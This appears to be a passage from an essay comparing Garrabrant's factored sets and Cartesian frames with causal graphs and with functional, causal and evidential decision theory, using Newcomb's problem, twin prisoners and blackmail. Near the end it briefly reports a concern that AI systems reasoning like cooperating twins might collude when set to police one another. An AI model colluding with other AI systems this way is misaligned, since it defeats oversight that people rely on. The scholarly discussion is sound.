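- The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while it supposes something that arithmetic rules out. Its degrees of belief then no longer obey the laws of probability.
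- It is unclear whether the function's answers to other problems stay the same. If they change too, the theory could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

A small factored set suggests how one might respond. Suppose an agent hasn't worked out what its function returns in two problems, M and N, each with two possible answers. The set contains the four combinations of answers. Only one is mathematically possible, but a model that omits the function's code doesn't determine which. Surgery, which changes the answer to one problem and keeps the answer to the other, always gives another combination in the set, so no contradiction follows, and the agent can assign ordinary probabilities to the four combinations.

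The factorization also determines whether changing one answer changes the other. If the factors are the answers to M and N, we can change the answer to M without changing the answer to N. If the factors are the answer to M and whether the two answers match, changing the answer to M while holding the second factor fixed also changes the answer to N.

Under this response, the model works only if it omits information that the agent could get by running the function, and someone still has to choose the factors.

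Garrabrant hoped to get this kind of structure from logical induction, a method he and several colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities could take the place of experimental data. We might infer an order among mathematical facts, and so a logical counterpart of causality, by checking which statements are independent of each other.

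Garrabrant first considered using Pearl's methods, but came to think they were doomed because so many of the variables determine one another. For instance, the truth of "A and B" follows from the truth of A and the truth of B. Factored sets allow for such relations, and he thinks they come much closer to what he wants, though they are "still far from ready". One major obstacle is that logical induction will probably often produce nearly uniform distributions, which would make the inference fail. He raised a more basic reservation in an interview on AXRP, saying that logical induction puts everything "on top of time and I don't know what time is yet".

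Even if the inference worked, it might not be enough for functional decision theory. The two models of a two-bit string discussed earlier assign the same probabilities but have different implications for what would have happened if the first bit had been different. An order among logical facts could similarly fail to determine what would have happened if one of those facts had been different.

A simpler theory may also give similar verdicts. MacDermott and his co-authors suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. It needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each decision rule, so it requires no logical counterfactuals, and it agrees with functional decision theory on all three problems in the table. The two theories seem to disagree only in cases like the one where a medical condition causes both a pleasant habit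 and an illness. MacDermott and his co-authors note that philosophers question whether such cases are well defined. Schwarz, who is not an evidential decision theorist, thinks defenders of the evidential view have argued convincingly that these cases would have to be highly unusual.

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. That supposition may be false, but it isn't impossible. In the eight-element model of Newcomb's problem, it amounts to surgery on the factor for the agent's disposition, which has a definite result. The twin case is harder, because supposing that I am the kind of agent who stays silent changes my copy's behaviour only if we treat its disposition and mine as a single fact.

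### The same problems as causal graphs

Pearl's graphs are the frameworks' nearest competitor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein object that causal decision theorists who use these graphs have to treat the agent's action as an atomic node. An accurate description of the agent would show the action arising from a collection of transistors or neurons. The simplification may be convenient, but they doubt that it always lets causal decision theory identify the best action.

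A factored set can avoid this simplification by treating the states of the transistors as factors and the action as a partition that depends on many of them. But the action then carries less information than its history, so it isn't counterfactable, and "What if the agent had acted differently?" has no single answer. Making the action a factor gives a single answer, but it brings back the atomic action that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to avoid.

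Other authors have kept causal graphs and changed what the agent chooses. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. His "reflexive" models include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the agent's act. These mental states can also cause the prediction, so an agent that thinks of itself as deciding them as well as its act can one-box for causal reasons.

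Spohn's mental states, Yudkowsky's computation and the decision rule in a mechanised graph all play the same role as the disposition in the eight-element model. They come before both the prediction and the act, so no backward causation is needed. A two-boxer will reply in each case that the agent facing the boxes no longer chooses what came before the prediction. Factored sets offer no new answer to this objection, so Newcomb's problem alone gives us little reason to replace graphs with them.

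The frameworks have a clearer advantage when a model has to include the same thing at several levels of detail. Garrabrant said on AXRP that in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a single fact about what the agent does affects both how the box is filled and what the agent chooses. The problem seems circular only because logical time and physical time run in different directions. He thinks abstraction is needed more when the agent can also partly simulate Omega and see a prediction of its own choice. The agent could then try to defy the prediction. The simulation can't contain the agent's complete computation, because the simulation is part of that computation. The agent must therefore see a coarser version of what it will do, and in a factored set a coarser version never comes later than the detailed one.

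Graphs do have an advantage in the twin case, because they can have separate nodes for the agent's rule and its copy's rule, even if the two always match, and we can intervene on one of them. A factored set in which the two always match treats them as one partition. That suits a functional decision theorist, but a causal decision theorist will object that the model leaves out the possibility she wants to consider, in which she confesses and her copy doesn't. She can restore it by adding a factor for a malfunction in one of the machines, much as we added a slip to the model of Newcomb's problem.

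### The case for keeping causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists can reasonably ask why they need these frameworks. Lewis's formula already includes the agent's options and its hypotheses about what depends on them. If the agent is certain that it can't affect the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem, the formula implies that it should take both boxes.

They are right that Lewis's formula needs no supplement to recommend two-boxing. But as we saw, a slight doubt about the certainty is enough to reverse the verdict, so a causal theorist has to defend it on other grounds, such as what we know about physics. The frameworks don't weaken those grounds, but they make it easier to see how much the verdict depends on them.

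#### Does faring better make a choice rational?

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with more money, and supporters of functional decision theory treat this as evidence for their view. Schwarz replies that how well a theory's followers do depends on their surroundings. In a world where functional decision theorists get only bad options and causal decision theorists get good ones, an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would build one that follows causal decision theory.

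A commenter on his post answered that no decision theory can protect an agent from someone who punishes it for its theory, so this can't count against any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem. Schwarz finds this restriction unclear. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

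A frame can express part of what makes a decision problem fair. In a fair problem, two agents with the same policy have the same worlds in their rows, whatever theory led them to that policy. This condition excludes problems in which someone punishes agents for their decision theory. But it doesn't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem, because it is met both by the table that sorts cases by whether the box is full or empty and by the table that sorts them by whether the prediction is right or wrong.

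Schwarz and the commenter also disagreed about how to compare the theories. Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often do better than selfish causal ones when results are averaged over a population. But he thinks it is somewhat better to test each theory across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he says causal agents generally do better on that test. The population test counts the effect of an agent's policy on which problems it faces, and his doesn't, so each side's test assumes part of its own conclusion.

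#### Blackmail and parenthood

Schwarz's strongest appeal to intuition is a case of blackmail. A blackmailer will reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. According to Schwarz, functional decision theory implies that you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. He considers this insane, since you are already being blackmailed.

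The policy calculation favours refusing less often than this suggests. Suppose that ruin would cost you $100,000 and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse, so functional decision theory recommends paying the dollar to any ordinary blackmailer. Schwarz's objection still applies when the predictor is good enough, but such predictors are so unlike anyone we know that we should trust our intuitions about them less.

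Another of Schwarz's examples is harder for functional decision theory. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that it would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So the theory tells him to have children, and he is worse off than a causal decision theorist would be. The commenter argued that the story leads to an infinite regress, since the father must have had the same reason, and so must the grandfather. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and son to be reliable but not certain, so nothing in the story is impossible.

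Garrabrant's definition of observation doesn't help here, because the result depends on a judgement about families that we have to make before we build the model. If the son's decision shares a factor with his father's, it influences whether the son exists, so he can't "observe" his own existence in Garrabrant's sense or safely assume it. If the two decisions have separate factors, he can take his existence for granted and stay childless. The second model seems more sensible for most fathers and sons, whose reasoning has different causes even when it follows the same theory.

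#### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz also argues that we can get many of the benefits of functional decision theory by changing an agent's preferences. Suppose the prisoner cares as much about her copy's sentence as about her own, so that she counts their total years in prison. Silence then gives two years if the copy is silent and ten if the copy confesses, while confessing gives ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a causal decision theorist can choose it. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission has a causal reason to refuse a blackmailer.

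This wouldn't make the agent one-box, as Schwarz acknowledges, but he thinks situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in a world like ours. That is plausible for humans, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that it may not hold for AI systems, because other agents can copy or inspect their code. They also see a danger for safety proposals that rely on AI systems policing one another, because systems that reason like the cooperating twins might collude instead.

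### Contradictions, recommendations and data

A good model should let us state a problem without contradicting ourselves. Transparent Newcomb is a useful test, because careless versions of it are inconsistent. Suppose the predictor is perfect and fills the box exactly when the agent is actually going to take one box, instead of when it would do so on seeing the box full. The four policies then have different numbers of consistent outcomes:

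- The one-boxer finds the box full, and the two-boxer finds it empty.
- The conformist has two consistent outcomes: a full box and one-boxing, or an empty box and two-boxing.
- The rebel has none, because it takes both boxes if the box is full and only one if it is empty.

This version of the problem can't be written as a Cartesian frame, because a frame needs a world in every cell and no world fits in the rebel's row. Anyone who tries to write the frame therefore has to notice the mistake and fix it, by letting the prediction depend on how the agent responds to a full box.

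But mechanised graphs expose it too. If the predictor responds to the act and the agent responds to the prediction, the arrows form a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. MacDermott et al. recommend the same repair, making predictions depend on the decision rule. The frameworks are about as good as graphs here, and do better only when a problem contains copies or summaries that determine one another.

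Neither framework recommends an act. We could tell the agent to maximise expected utility over whichever factor we treat as its choice, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which factor that is. Functional decision theory identifies the choice with the output of a function, which exposes it to Schwarz's objections but also allows it to recommend an act.

The remaining test is whether an agent could learn the structure of its problem from data. MacDermott and his co-authors describe what each theory would require. An evidential agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they see, do and receive. A causal agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts to similar agents. The assignment has to come from outside the situation, because a predictor who foresaw it would adjust the boxes to match. For an updateless causal agent,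 the experimenter would assign whole decision rules. No one has described an experiment, even in principle, from which a functional agent could learn what it needs to know.

With a factored set, we can sometimes infer an order from observation alone, without an experimenter or a list of variables. None of the decision theories offers anything like this. In Newcomb's problem, however, the inferred order is fragile, as we saw earlier. Garrabrant also said on AXRP that the method makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times", and an agent that meets Omega once can't repeat the trial. It could use records of other agents, but then it would have to justify treating itself as one of them, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about that too.

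### What Garrabrant claims, and what came next

Garrabrant says only that factored sets may provide the tools to straighten out the loops that arise when an agent's model of the future influences its decision. He does not claim to have found a better decision theory.

Some of his remarks on AXRP suggest that he wasn't working toward a decision rule. He didn't plan to work much with probability, and valued orthogonality partly because it let him avoid probability. He hoped to carry over much of the work on Cartesian frames, which also don't use probability. He also felt more confused about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets. He used to think of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's predictions. That idea is harder to fit into a theory meant to describe the real order of time. He tentatively suggested instead that an agent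 might be something whose internal order of time differs from the order in physics, and expressed what he called a vague hope that conditional time could make this precise.

His 2022 proposal to replace an unclear event with a more specific one comes closer to a decision rule, but it leaves open the choice that divides evidential and causal decision theorists.

The later mathematical work has focused on independence rather than decisions, both in the main results of Garrabrant and colleagues on factored space models and in Mayer's for infinite sets. A decision theorist could use these results to describe what an agent's choice affects, but would still have to say what the choice is and how to rank the options.
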